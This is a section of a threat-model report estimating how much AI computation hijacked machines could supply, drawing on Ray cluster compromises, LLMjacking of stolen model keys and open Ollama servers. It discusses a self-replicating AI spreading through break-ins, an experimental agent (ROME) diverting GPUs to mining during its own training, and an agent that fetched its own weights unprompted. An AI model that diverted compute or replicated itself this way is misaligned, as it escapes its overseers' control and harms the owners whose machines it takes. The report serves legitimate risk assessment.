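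### Ray, which trusts anyone who can reach it

Public reports of hijacked AI clusters most often involve Ray, a free program that divides a large job into tasks, runs them on many machines, and collects the results. Users submit jobs, which can contain any code, through the cluster's control page. On the hijacked clusters, Ray did not ask for a password, so anyone who could reach the control page could run programs on the whole cluster.

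Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw. Ray is designed to run whatever code users submit, and they tell owners in the documentation to keep it on a tightly controlled private network. After the first attacks, they fixed some related problems and published advice, including the statement that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, provides a tool that checks whether a cluster is open.

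Oligo, which sells protection for running software, replies that many owners ignore the advice. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that three major public catalogues of flaws and attacks list the problem despite the maintainers' objection.

Ray is safe where its maintainers say to use it, but Oligo is right that many people use it elsewhere. Because the maintainers consider Ray's behaviour normal, there was no corrected version for owners to install. The number of vulnerable clusters therefore doesn't fall the way it usually does after a patch. Owners have to secure their clusters one at a time, while new users may be exposing others.

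### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo saw intruders exploiting open Ray clusters in late 2023 and described the attacks in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. It called the attacks the first known campaign against AI systems in active use. The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and copied data from running jobs. Oligo says the intruders compromised thousands of servers.

In early November 2025, Oligo found that a different group, which used the name IronErn440, was doing much the same thing with more automation. Its campaign may have started as early as September 2024. The group sent a harmless test job to many addresses and noted which ones ran it. It then submitted a job that got a list of every working node from Ray and assigned a copy of the malware to each. The group needed to break into each cluster only once, because the cluster's own scheduler delivered the miner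 to all the other machines, whereas Mirai had to guess a password for every camera it infected.

The malware usually used about 60% of a cluster's processors and GPUs, which left capacity for the owner's jobs to continue. But Oligo also saw hijacked machines running at nearly full load.

Oligo calls the campaign a self-spreading worm, and hijacked clusters did search for other open ones. But in Oligo's step-by-step description, a new victim first reports to the attackers, who then send the full malware. This is closer to Mirai's loader than to a worm that needs no operator. The difference may be small in practice, since Oligo suspects the whole process was automated.

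The hijacked machines fetched updated instructions every 15 minutes from a page on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the page on November 5, and by November 10 the group had a new one on GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked the group's account on November 17, and the group opened another within two hours.

### What the intruders got from the clusters

One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting it at over $3 million a year in one passage and $4 million in another. Even the higher figure is less than 46 cents an hour per node. They also say an A100 GPU rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so most of these nodes must have been fairly cheap machines without one.

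The group looked for A100s, and Oligo found it mining on some. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this "a goldmine" because A100s are expensive to rent, but the owner pays that rent, and mining on an A100 earns only about two cents an hour at mid-2026 rates.

The data on the clusters was probably worth more. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, AI models and datasets. Other clusters held cloud keys and a password that gave full administrator rights to a production database.

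Several groups of intruders competed for the same open clusters. IronErn440's scripts shut down rival miners, blocked their connections to mining pools and tried to keep other intruders from getting back in. The scripts also installed a denial-of-service tool and aimed it at a type of port that mining pools often use, perhaps to attack competitors.

Some of these scripts shut down any program using more than a quarter of the processor, apart from the group's own miner. They sometimes killed the owner's work, which made the group more likely to be noticed. Unlike the miners' scripts on ordinary cloud servers, these would also kill an AI program running on the processor, though one that did nearly all its work on a GPU might escape.

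### How many Ray servers are exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet as more than 230,000 in their introduction and over 200,000 later. Oligo reported a few thousand during the first campaign. A caption describes the growth as tenfold, but ten times a few thousand would be well under 200,000.

The count of 230,000 Ray servers comes from Shodan, whose label for the industrial software CODESYS was confirmed for only about one device in 83. If its Ray label were equally unreliable, the real number would be about 2,800. The two error rates may differ, but the example shows that a total near 5,000 is possible.

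Oligo's figure of 230,000 is also doubtful because Censys found AI software of every kind at only 164,088 addresses in about October 2025, a month before Oligo published. If Censys was looking for Ray, there can't have been 230,000 addresses running it. But Censys may not have been looking for Ray, and Shodan may have counted several services at one address.

Oligo also says that some of the servers are honeypots, without estimating how many, and that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. The 230,000 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many clusters a stranger could take over, and a few thousand seems more likely.

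Markovic (2026) reports in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that a much narrower count, from October 2026, found hundreds of GPU servers exposed through an Nvidia monitoring tool. This is a minimum for exposed GPU servers, since many owners don't use that tool or don't leave it open.

Counting addresses can also understate the problem. One open control page may lead to a single test machine or to a thousand nodes, so 5,000 real Ray servers could give access to many more machines than 5,000 ordinary servers. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many nodes or GPUs are behind the exposed Ray servers.

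### AI gateways in 2026

In 2026 intruders also attacked the programs that connect companies to AI models. LiteLLM is a free gateway that passes a company's requests to different models and holds the keys needed to use them. Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins to AI systems in August, one of them through LiteLLM. In the LiteLLM break-in, the intruders stole passwords and keys, copied data from a database, installed a miner and arranged to keep their access. Microsoft thinks they probably got in through known flaws in a gateway that was open to the internet.

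In July, the security company Darktrace described a hijacked LiteLLM server, an AI gateway with access to Amazon Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the intruder used the server for ordinary mining. A gateway is a poor place to mine because it only passes on requests and doesn't need a GPU. The intruder may have been running an automatic script and never noticed that the server could also reach expensive models.

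Attacks on this kind of software are now routine. The security company Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and many other AI programs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Keeping a gateway off the public internet doesn't prevent every attack either. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October, hackers used stolen access tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM on two sites where people normally download it. Anyone who installed one of those versions also installed the malware, even on a private network.

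The largest of these campaigns with a published count is PoeLLM, which had infected more than 3,400 servers since April, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, according to Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, has followed it since June. Most of the infected servers seem to run outdated versions of LiteLLM or Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on a user's own machine. Hundreds of others run a PDF converter or a tool for programmers.

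Infected servers mine cryptocurrency and scan for new victims. They find their command server by converting certain words of a poem on GitHub into an IP address, so the operator can move the server by editing the poem. GitHub can delete the poem, whereas the blockchain record that Kimwolf's operators used can't be deleted.

PoeLLM is small for a botnet. Even if all 3,400 servers were still infected and each earned 26 cents a day, they would bring in less than $900 a day. The number of servers equals only about 1.3% of the number of addresses where Censys found AI software in July, although some of PoeLLM's victims run other programs.

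Ray clusters are still targets. In late October 2026 the security company Elastic saw intruders enter through an exposed part of Ray and install a set of programs called SANSAR. The intruders listed the available GPUs, then set up one miner for ordinary processors and another for GPUs, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026).

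SANSAR also falsifies the readings that owners use to check whether their GPUs are busy, so the GPUs appear idle. A power meter outside the machine or an unusually slow job could still reveal the mining, because it uses electricity and slows other work.

### Frontier laboratories' training clusters

Either these Ray clusters and gateways were reachable from the internet, or their owners had installed malicious software. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, normally train them on private clusters. No intruder is publicly known to have mined cryptocurrency on a frontier laboratory's private cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that many of the exposed Ray servers belong to start-ups, research labs and cloud-hosted AI projects, but they name no frontier laboratory. The closest known case is ROME, an experimental AI agent that diverted GPUs to mining during its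 own training, with no intruder involved.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such mining is rare, because a company that finds a miner may delete it and tell nobody. But there are other good reasons to expect it to be rare. If a miner slows a few of the GPUs in a large training run, the rest have to wait for them, and engineers watch the speed of these runs closely because every lost hour is expensive. To go unnoticed, a miner would have to stay so small that it would earn almost nothing.

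A private network also keeps these clusters out of internet-wide scans, but it doesn't protect them from someone with a valid login. The Sarov engineers worked for the centre whose computers they used, and the 2020 intruders moved between supercomputers with researchers' stolen keys. To get into a frontier laboratory's cluster, an intruder would probably have to start with one of its employees.

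## Stolen model access and open model servers

With a paying customer's stolen key, someone can use a powerful AI model without breaking into the laboratory that built it. Thieves have used other people's accounts this way since at least 2024, and people now also use models on private machines that their owners left open. So hijacked resources already run AI models, though nearly always for a person's purposes.

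### Two ways to use someone else's model

Companies that run AI models for customers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), counting both the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. The customer's software identifies itself with a key, and anyone who copies that key can send requests from anywhere at the customer's expense. The thief can use the best models on sale, but the provider can monitor the requests and cancel the key.

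An open model server requires no key. Many such servers run Ollama, which normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An owner can change one setting to let other machines connect, perhaps to use a desktop computer's model from a laptop. Ollama doesn't require a password, so a stranger who finds the address can send requests too. The owner pays for the electricity, and no provider monitors for abuse. But the stranger can use only a model small enough to fit on that machine.

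An open gateway such as LiteLLM combines the two, because a stranger can use the company's paid models without ever seeing its keys.

A self-replicating AI that used other people's models would not need to copy gigabytes of parameters. It could consist of a small program, instructions and notes, and might fit on a machine far too small to run a model. But a different model would then make its decisions, and the program would stop working whenever it lost access to a model.

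### The market in stolen access

In May 2024, Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes more than 85,000 requests that intruders sent to Amazon Bedrock through stolen accounts over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, much of it sexual. One user seems to have been a student at a Russian university who was working on a chatbot for looking up timetables and grades. Sysdig says that some sellers provide stolen access to people whom AI companies have banned or who live in countries under sanctions.

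Thieves usually sell access through a proxy, a server that holds many stolen keys and uses them to forward buyers' requests. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes one that charged $30 for 30 days of access. The proxy's own usage statistics showed 2.2 billion tokens and about 133,000 prompts in four and a half days. It had 36 keys at the time.

The proxy's counter put the total cost at $21,868, but it priced every token at the lower rate that providers charge for text a model reads. Sysdig used the average of the reading and writing rates and got nearly $50,000, which is probably too high. The average prompt used almost 17,000 tokens, and models seldom write answers that long, so most of the tokens must have been text the model read.

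Even at the lower figure, the operator would have needed nearly 4,800 subscribers to cover the cost of legitimate access to the models. Only 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig looked. Claude models on Amazon's cloud accounted for about four fifths of the cost, and the proxy held a single key for them. Unless the operator had been replacing cancelled keys, one Amazon customer lost about $18,000 in less than five days.

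Some sellers also look for open servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and their decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. A network of bots scanned for open AI servers. Between two and eight hours later, on average, machines linked to the marketplace tested which models the servers offered and how good the answers were. Some of the 35,000 sessions came from a separate group looking for ways into company systems, and by late January this group accounted for 60% of the traffic.

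Selling model access can earn far more than mining. The proxy that Sysdig found used 36 keys to consume about $4,800 worth of model time a day, by Sysdig's low estimate. At the marketplace's discounts, that would sell for $1,900 to $2,900, about what 10,000 hijacked servers would earn in a day from mining Monero at late-2026 prices. The proxy's operator probably earned much less, because the subscriptions were so cheap.

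The largest losses are now much higher. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that these thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. David's summary of Google's findings, *LLMjacking* (2026), says some victims lost more than $100,000 in a single day. Some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. David also mentions a service that sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, which Google believes runs on stolen keys.

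These are real charges, whereas Sysdig's older figure of $46,000 a day was a modelled worst case. But they are probably much higher than typical, because a customer with a low spending limit can't lose that much.

### 175,108 open model servers

*Silent Brothers*, by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, is the largest study of open model servers. It scanned for Ollama servers that anyone could reach and recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

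Most of the hosts were not open for long. The table uses SentinelLABS' percentages to estimate how many there were of each kind.

| How often the scans found the host | Hosts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | about 63,000 | under 1% |
| 2 to 100 times | about 89,000 | about 23% |
| More than 100 times | about 23,000 | nearly 76% |

The 23,000 hosts in the last row, 13% of the total, are the persistent core. The scans found each of them about 240 times on average. The total of 175,108 is a much less useful measure of what is available, because the scans made only about 24,700 observations a day and so can't have found more hosts than that on an average day. Changing addresses and decoys may also inflate the total, as in other scans.

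SentinelLABS also picked out about 5,000 hosts that combined capable models with high availability. They were up 87% of the time on average, which means about three hours of downtime a day. They were much steadier than the hijacked cameras and routers in the Hajime botnet, which typically dropped out within hours.

The hosts were in both homes and data centres, but the proportions depend on how one classifies their networks. By one method, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. Home machines tended to store more models but were less often running one when scanned. Machines rented from small cloud companies were more dependable.

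SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network that 16% to 19% of hosts were on, depending on the method. No company can switch all these servers off at once.

### What the servers can run

Most of these servers run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and models of 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion were nearly as common. The most popular families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order.

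Most of the models were also compressed. Developers usually publish a model with 16 bits per parameter, but 72% of the model formats that SentinelLABS saw used about 4 bits and 19% used 16. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes instead of 16, and one with 14 billion needs about 7. Either would fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A model with 400 billion parameters would still need 200 gigabytes, and few of these hosts are likely to have that much memory.

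The size of the models limits what a stranger can do with them. A small model can write spam, draft a phishing email or pick passwords out of a file. It is much worse at long tasks in which each step depends on the last, because it makes more mistakes and they accumulate. Someone who combined a thousand such servers could write a thousand times as many emails, but not better ones. Adding servers would also not improve the decisions of an AI program that relied on them.

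Just over 48% of hosts advertised "tool calling", in which a model writes a request for other software to run code or look something up. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when a server has no password. The label shows only that the model can write such a request in the right format. Connected software has to carry it out, and that software may belong to the server's owner or to a stranger using the server. At least 201 hosts gave their models standard instructions to ignore safety limits.

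Because so many hosts run the same few models in the same formats, a flaw in one popular format could affect a large share of them at once. That would help an attacker who found the flaw first, but it would equally harm an AI program that depended on these servers.

### An attack tool that used an open server

On June 12, 2026, Sysdig saw someone use an open Ollama server to make the decisions for an automated hacking tool. According to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), the tool identified the software on a target, looked for known flaws, wrote code to test them and then tried to break in. At each stage it sent the model a request with full instructions, which Sysdig could see because it had access to the server. The step the tool ran most often, well over a hundred times, was searching files for passwords and keys.

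The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool connected again two days later for another six and a half. All the connections came from home or small-business internet addresses in India. The developer added new stages and rewrote old ones during the first session, so the tool was evidently unfinished.

In one version of the tool, the model could only suggest attacks, and a separate ordinary program checked whether they had worked. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable model, and it may let a small one do more than it could alone. Clark doesn't give a success rate, so it isn't clear how much the small models achieved.

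The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama does not supply. The developer had apparently written the tool for paid services and then connected it to a free server. Of the four open-weight models, three had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, about the size that SentinelLABS found on most hosts. The fourth was a 70-billion-parameter model with its safety training removed.

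Every target was on a private network. Some were made-up practice applications, and one set of addresses matched those of Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers. Clark says the developer's intention is unclear and that the tool could have a legitimate use, although using the server without permission was still illegal. The developer used stolen computing power to develop a hacking tool, but nobody has shown that the tool attacked a real victim.

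A month earlier, Sysdig had documented an AI-driven attack that went further, reaching a victim's internal database in four steps, but that model ran somewhere Sysdig couldn't observe. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys.

### The React2Keys campaign

In November 2026 an attacker used stolen servers, cloud accounts and AI access to find more victims. *React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, reports that the attacker stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 19,000 victims, and that the attack affected more than 400 organisations. CloudSEK got these numbers from the attacker's own files, which include a log with 1.9 million lines and are better evidence of break-ins than a scan.

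Most of the thefts took place between November 9 and 19, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026). The attacker got in through React2Shell, a flaw that mining groups had used to break into many servers in December 2025. A patch had been available for nearly a year. The attacker's software checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes, so it could probe a new site within minutes of its launch.

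IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes how the attacker's software estimated what each stolen key was worth and tested the most valuable first. It tried AI keys with about ten model providers. The attacker also stole logins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran AI requests on the victims' subscriptions. If a stolen Amazon account did not yet have access to Anthropic's models, a script requested it in the victim's name. The attacker then used some of the stolen cloud accounts for more of the scanning.

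*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims paid for most of the campaign. An AI program outside human control would need a similar cycle, in which each break-in provides the computing power and model access for the next. React2Keys isn't an example of such a program, because ThreatRoundup describes a financially motivated operator using AI for help. Much of the work, such as trying one known flaw on many websites, doesn't require AI.

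Patching a server did not end the theft, because stolen keys keep working until the owner replaces them. The attacker also added a login key to hijacked servers in order to return later. The same software was much less successful against WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Of the 2,939 WordPress hosts it scanned, only four had the flaws it checked for.

### The Mycelium advertisement

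In July 2026 the security company Flare described an advertisement on a criminal forum for Mycelium, which the seller presented as a botnet for running AI. It was the first such offer Flare had seen (Morag, 2026, *Mycelium Framework*). According to the seller, Mycelium checks which processors, GPUs, local AI models and stolen keys each hijacked machine has, then assigns it suitable work. A machine with a key for a leading model might write messages to company executives, while one with a small local model would produce spam. Machines with neither would scan for new victims.

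Nobody has shown that Mycelium works. The seller provided no source code or demonstration, and Flare found no other trace of it on criminal forums. Morag accepts that the advertisement may be fake but thinks the design is feasible, since criminals have already used most of the individual techniques. Flare sells monitoring of such forums, so it has some financial incentive to take advertisements on them seriously.

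Parts of the idea are clearly realistic, since the React2Keys attacker was already ranking stolen keys by value and using stolen accounts for further attacks. Mycelium's local models seem less likely to be a large resource, because few ordinary computers have one installed. SentinelLABS found only about 23,000 persistent Ollama hosts worldwide, though its scans would have missed any behind a home router and closed to outside connections.

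## How much AI computation hijacked machines could supply

In late 2026, hijacked machines could probably supply about as much AI computation as 1,000 H100s, which are data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nobody has measured the total, and it could plausibly be equivalent to between 100 and 5,000 H100s. Most of it would come from a small number of badly secured AI clusters, and almost none from the millions of hijacked cameras, routers and TV boxes. A thousand H100s could run a few thousand copies of a medium-sized model, but would need many years to train a leading one.

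### Memory, speed and network links

A hijacked machine is useful for AI only if it has enough memory to hold a model and can run it at a reasonable speed. Some jobs also need a fast connection to other machines.

The memory a model needs depends on its size and how far it has been compressed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and ran on a single A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A related model with 122 billion parameters needed two H100s.

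Speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip can read its own memory, because a model has to read every parameter it uses each time it writes a token. For one request at a time, the limit is roughly:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and the active weights are the parameters the model uses for each token. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so it can write at most 37 tokens per second with the 54-gigabyte model, and real software is usually somewhat slower. Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model uses 10 billion, so it needs memory for all 122 billion but can write about as fast as a model with 10 billion.

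Reading a prompt is different because the model can process many tokens at once, so the limit is how fast the chip can calculate. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token prompt takes the 27-billion-parameter model about 540 trillion operations. An H100 can do about a million billion 16-bit operations per second, or one petaflop/s, and an A100 can do about 0.31 petaflop/s. At 30% of its top speed, the A100 would read the prompt in about six seconds.

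Network speed hardly matters for a model that fits on one machine, since prompts and answers are only text. It matters a great deal when a model is split across several machines, because each has to wait for the others.

### Cameras, routers and TV boxes

At its peak, the Mirai botnet had about 600,000 devices. If each could do a billion useful operations per second, which is generous for a cheap camera, together they could do 0.6 petaflop/s, less than one H100 GPU can do.

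None of those devices could hold a useful model. Many cameras and routers of that period had well under 256 megabytes of memory, and a very small model with a billion parameters takes up 500 megabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

Splitting a model among many devices solves the memory problem but makes the model too slow to be useful. Compressed to 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 gigabytes. If each camera could spare 32 megabytes, one copy would need about 420 cameras, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. At 50 milliseconds per step, each token would take 21 seconds and a 1,000-token answer almost six hours, even if the cameras calculated instantly.

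The chain would also keep breaking as cameras dropped out. Half of the Hajime botnet's devices dropped out within about 5.5 hours. At that rate, the chain of 420 cameras would lose one every 68 seconds, or about one for every three tokens it produced.

If each of the 1.8 million TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet could do 10 billion operations per second, the botnet would have about as much computing power as 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Many of the boxes have one or two gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with a billion parameters, which could do little more than write spam.

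### Ordinary servers

Servers without GPUs are more useful for AI than people tend to think. Criminal Monero mining may use the equivalent of about 31,000 servers with at least 16 processor cores each. Each server can do very roughly a trillion operations per second, so together they would equal about 31 H100 GPUs.

Hijacked servers compare much better with H100s on memory bandwidth. An older server might read 100 gigabytes per second from memory, so 31,000 of them would together match about 925 H100s. One such server could generate up to 14 tokens per second with a 14-billion-parameter model compressed to 7 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 17.5 gigabytes of memory, which many servers have, and could in theory generate 67 tokens per second.

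The servers would be slow to read long prompts. At half its top speed, a server would need two minutes to read 10,000 tokens with that model and more than nine minutes with the 14-billion-parameter one. This would seriously hamper an AI agent, which keeps reading program output, web pages and error messages. A GPU can also write answers to many requests during a single pass through its memory, so the estimate of 31 H100s is a better guide for bulk work than 925.

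### Open model servers

The open Ollama servers already have models installed, so a stranger doesn't need to copy anything to them. SentinelLABS counted 5,000 steady, capable hosts, of which about 4,350 were available at a typical moment. They were running an average of 1.8 models each.

SentinelLABS did not publish the hosts' memory bandwidth. The table assumes a model with 11 billion parameters, the middle of the most common size range, compressed to 4 bits per weight, so its active weights take up 5.5 gigabytes.

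| Hardware in every host | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Tokens per second, one host | Tokens per second, 4,350 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PC processor | 50 | 9 | 40,000 |
| Mid-range gaming card | 400 | 73 | 316,000 |
| High-end gaming card | 1,000 | 182 | 791,000 |

The real hosts are surely a mixture, so the middle row is a reasonable guess. At that level, they would support about 4,350 conversations at once, each at a comfortable speed. But the owners' requests would take up some of that capacity, and other strangers would probably be using the same servers.

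If each of the 5,000 hosts had a mid-range gaming card that can do 50 trillion operations per second, together they would equal about 250 H100s. They would equal about five H100s with ordinary processors and about 750 with high-end cards.

### AI clusters

A single A100 GPU can do about half as many operations per second as the whole Mirai botnet could at its peak. Hijacked AI clusters therefore matter far more to the estimate than hijacked devices, but the number of GPUs in the few thousand exposed Ray clusters is its most uncertain part.

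The table shows an invented but plausible distribution for 5,000 clusters.

| A100s in each cluster | Number of clusters | Total A100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 32 | 90 | 2,880 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 |

The total is 10,480 A100s. The ten largest clusters make up 0.2% of all clusters but hold 38% of the GPUs, and the hundred largest hold about two thirds. One more cluster with 400 GPUs would add as much as another hundred small ones. If the ten largest were instead training clusters with 4,000 GPUs each, the total would be more than 46,000.

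A reasonable middle estimate is about 10,000 A100s, equal to roughly 3,100 H100s. The true number could easily be as low as 1,000 A100s, because the largest hijacked cluster with a published size seems to have consisted mostly of cheap machines. It could also be as high as 50,000 if a few owners of big clusters have been careless.

Stolen cloud accounts can add GPUs for a short time. A thief who ran up a $1 million bill renting A100s at $2 an hour would get 500,000 GPU-hours, equal to running 57 A100s for a year, but few customers would let a bill grow that large.

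### How long a model takes to copy

A program has to copy its model to a new machine before it can run there. The transfer time in seconds is the model's size in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model is 54 gigabytes, or 432 billion bits.

| Link | 16 bits per parameter (54 GB) | 4 bits per parameter (13.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, 10 gigabits per second | 43 seconds | 11 seconds |
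| Data centre, 1 gigabit per second | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Home download, 100 megabits per second | 72 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Home upload, 20 megabits per second | 6 hours | 90 minutes |

Home connections usually send data much more slowly than they receive it, so copying a model from a hijacked home PC is slow. But a self-replicating program that runs on an open-weight model can download the model from a public site instead. In a few of the successful runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent did this unprompted, using Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. A program that runs on a stolen, unpublished model could not do this unless someone had leaked the model.

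In data centres, copying the model takes up only a small part of the time it needs to spread to a new machine. In one of these experiments, the 27-billion-parameter model spread through a chain of three new machines, which the researchers had set up to be vulnerable, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Even at one gigabit per second, the copying would have taken seven of those 54 minutes. The agent needed the rest to break in, install software and start the new copy.

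If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 10,000 in about 13 hours. That is far shorter than the ten days the researchers cite as the median time to detect an intrusion at a company. The number of open GPU machines would therefore limit the population long before copying speed did. The researchers also think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into.

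### Allowing for churn and detection

A hijacker keeps losing machines to restarts, rivals and alert owners. If the hijacker gains r machines a day and keeps each for an average of L days, the number held at any time settles at:

N = r × L

If a hijacker could keep each A100 for ten days, holding 10,000 at once would require taking over 1,000 new ones every day. If only about 10,000 are exposed worldwide, that rate would exhaust them in ten days unless owners exposed new ones just as quickly. Owners who found an intruder would presumably close the opening, at least sometimes.

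Machines that stay in a botnet only briefly also spend a larger share of their time there receiving the model. Sending the full 54-gigabyte model from one home to another takes six hours. If home PCs dropped out as often as Hajime's devices, more than half would be gone before the model arrived.

Hijackers can't use all of a machine's capacity, even while they control it. The malware in the second ShadowRay campaign usually took about 60% of a cluster. If hijackers also lost half their time on each cluster to detection, setup and rivals, they would get 30% of its capacity. For ordinary servers, half of capacity is a fair guess. The Ollama hosts have 87% uptime, so if hijackers split that time equally with other users, they would get about 43%.

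| Machines | Capacity in H100s | Share a hijacker could use | Usable H100s | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 cameras and routers | 0.6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 million TV boxes | 18 | Almost none | 0 | 0 |
| 31,000 ordinary servers | 31 | 50% | 15 | 5 to 80 |
| 5,000 steady Ollama hosts | 250 | 43% | 110 | 2 to 330 |
| AI clusters with 10,000 A100s | 3,100 | 30% | 940 | 90 to 4,700 |
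| Total | 3,400 | | about 1,000 | 100 to 5,000 |

Estimates for ordinary servers range from 10,000 to 155,000 machines. All the low estimates together total the equivalent of about 100 H100s, and all the high estimates about 5,000. AI clusters account for nearly 90% of the middle estimate, so a good count of the GPUs in open Ray clusters would improve it more than further device scans would.

These are totals for all hijackers together, so a single AI population would get all of this only if it had no rivals.

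With 30% of the time on 10,000 A100s, such a population could keep about 3,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model running, one per GPU. Each copy could handle perhaps ten tasks at once, because the model leaves some of the A100's memory free. A population that large would be very hard to remove, even though it would use little computing power by the AI industry's standards.

### Comparison with the world's AI capacity

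The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on their top speed at 8-bit precision rather than the 16-bit precision used above. This barely affects the comparison, because an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at either precision.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Data centres need time to install new chips, so probably only about 12 to 16 million were running. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. If that continued through 2026, 31 to 42 million would be running at the end of the year.

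A thousand H100s would be about 0.003% of this, and 5,000 would be no more than 0.02%. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. At that rate, it ships 1,000 H100-equivalents in a little over an hour.

The comparison may overstate how much AI computation hijacked machines could supply, because hijackers are more likely to find older chips. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew by 4.6 times in the same year, much faster than raw computing speed, because newer chips are better suited to this work.

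The world total also provides a rough check on the estimate. According to Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the running capacity at the end of 2025, so other organisations and other uses, such as choosing which posts to show on social media, accounted for at least 6 million H100-equivalents. If strangers could get into one in a thousand of these, they would have 6,000, nearly twice the 3,400 in the table before discounts. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is right, but the two figures are of similar size.

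Epoch AI also found that five large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of this capacity may still be vulnerable, because the companies rent many of their machines to customers, who can leave a control page open on hardware that the companies guard carefully.

The supply of hijackable GPUs will probably grow as more organisations rent or buy GPUs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If owners remain as careless as they are now, the hijacked supply could grow at a similar rate and still be a tiny share of the total.

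### Training a new model

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. People often compare the totals for the largest models with 10^26 operations, which some laws and proposals use as a threshold for regulation.

Suppose a hijacker controlled 10,000 A100s without interruption and kept them at 30% of their top speed, a normal rate for training. Each A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so together they would do:

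10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 9.4 × 10^17 operations per second

Reaching 10^26 would take 107 million seconds, or about 3.4 years. If the hijacker could use the machines only 30% of the time, the same computation would take more than 11 years. No known cryptojacking campaign has kept control of a large AI cluster for anywhere near that long.

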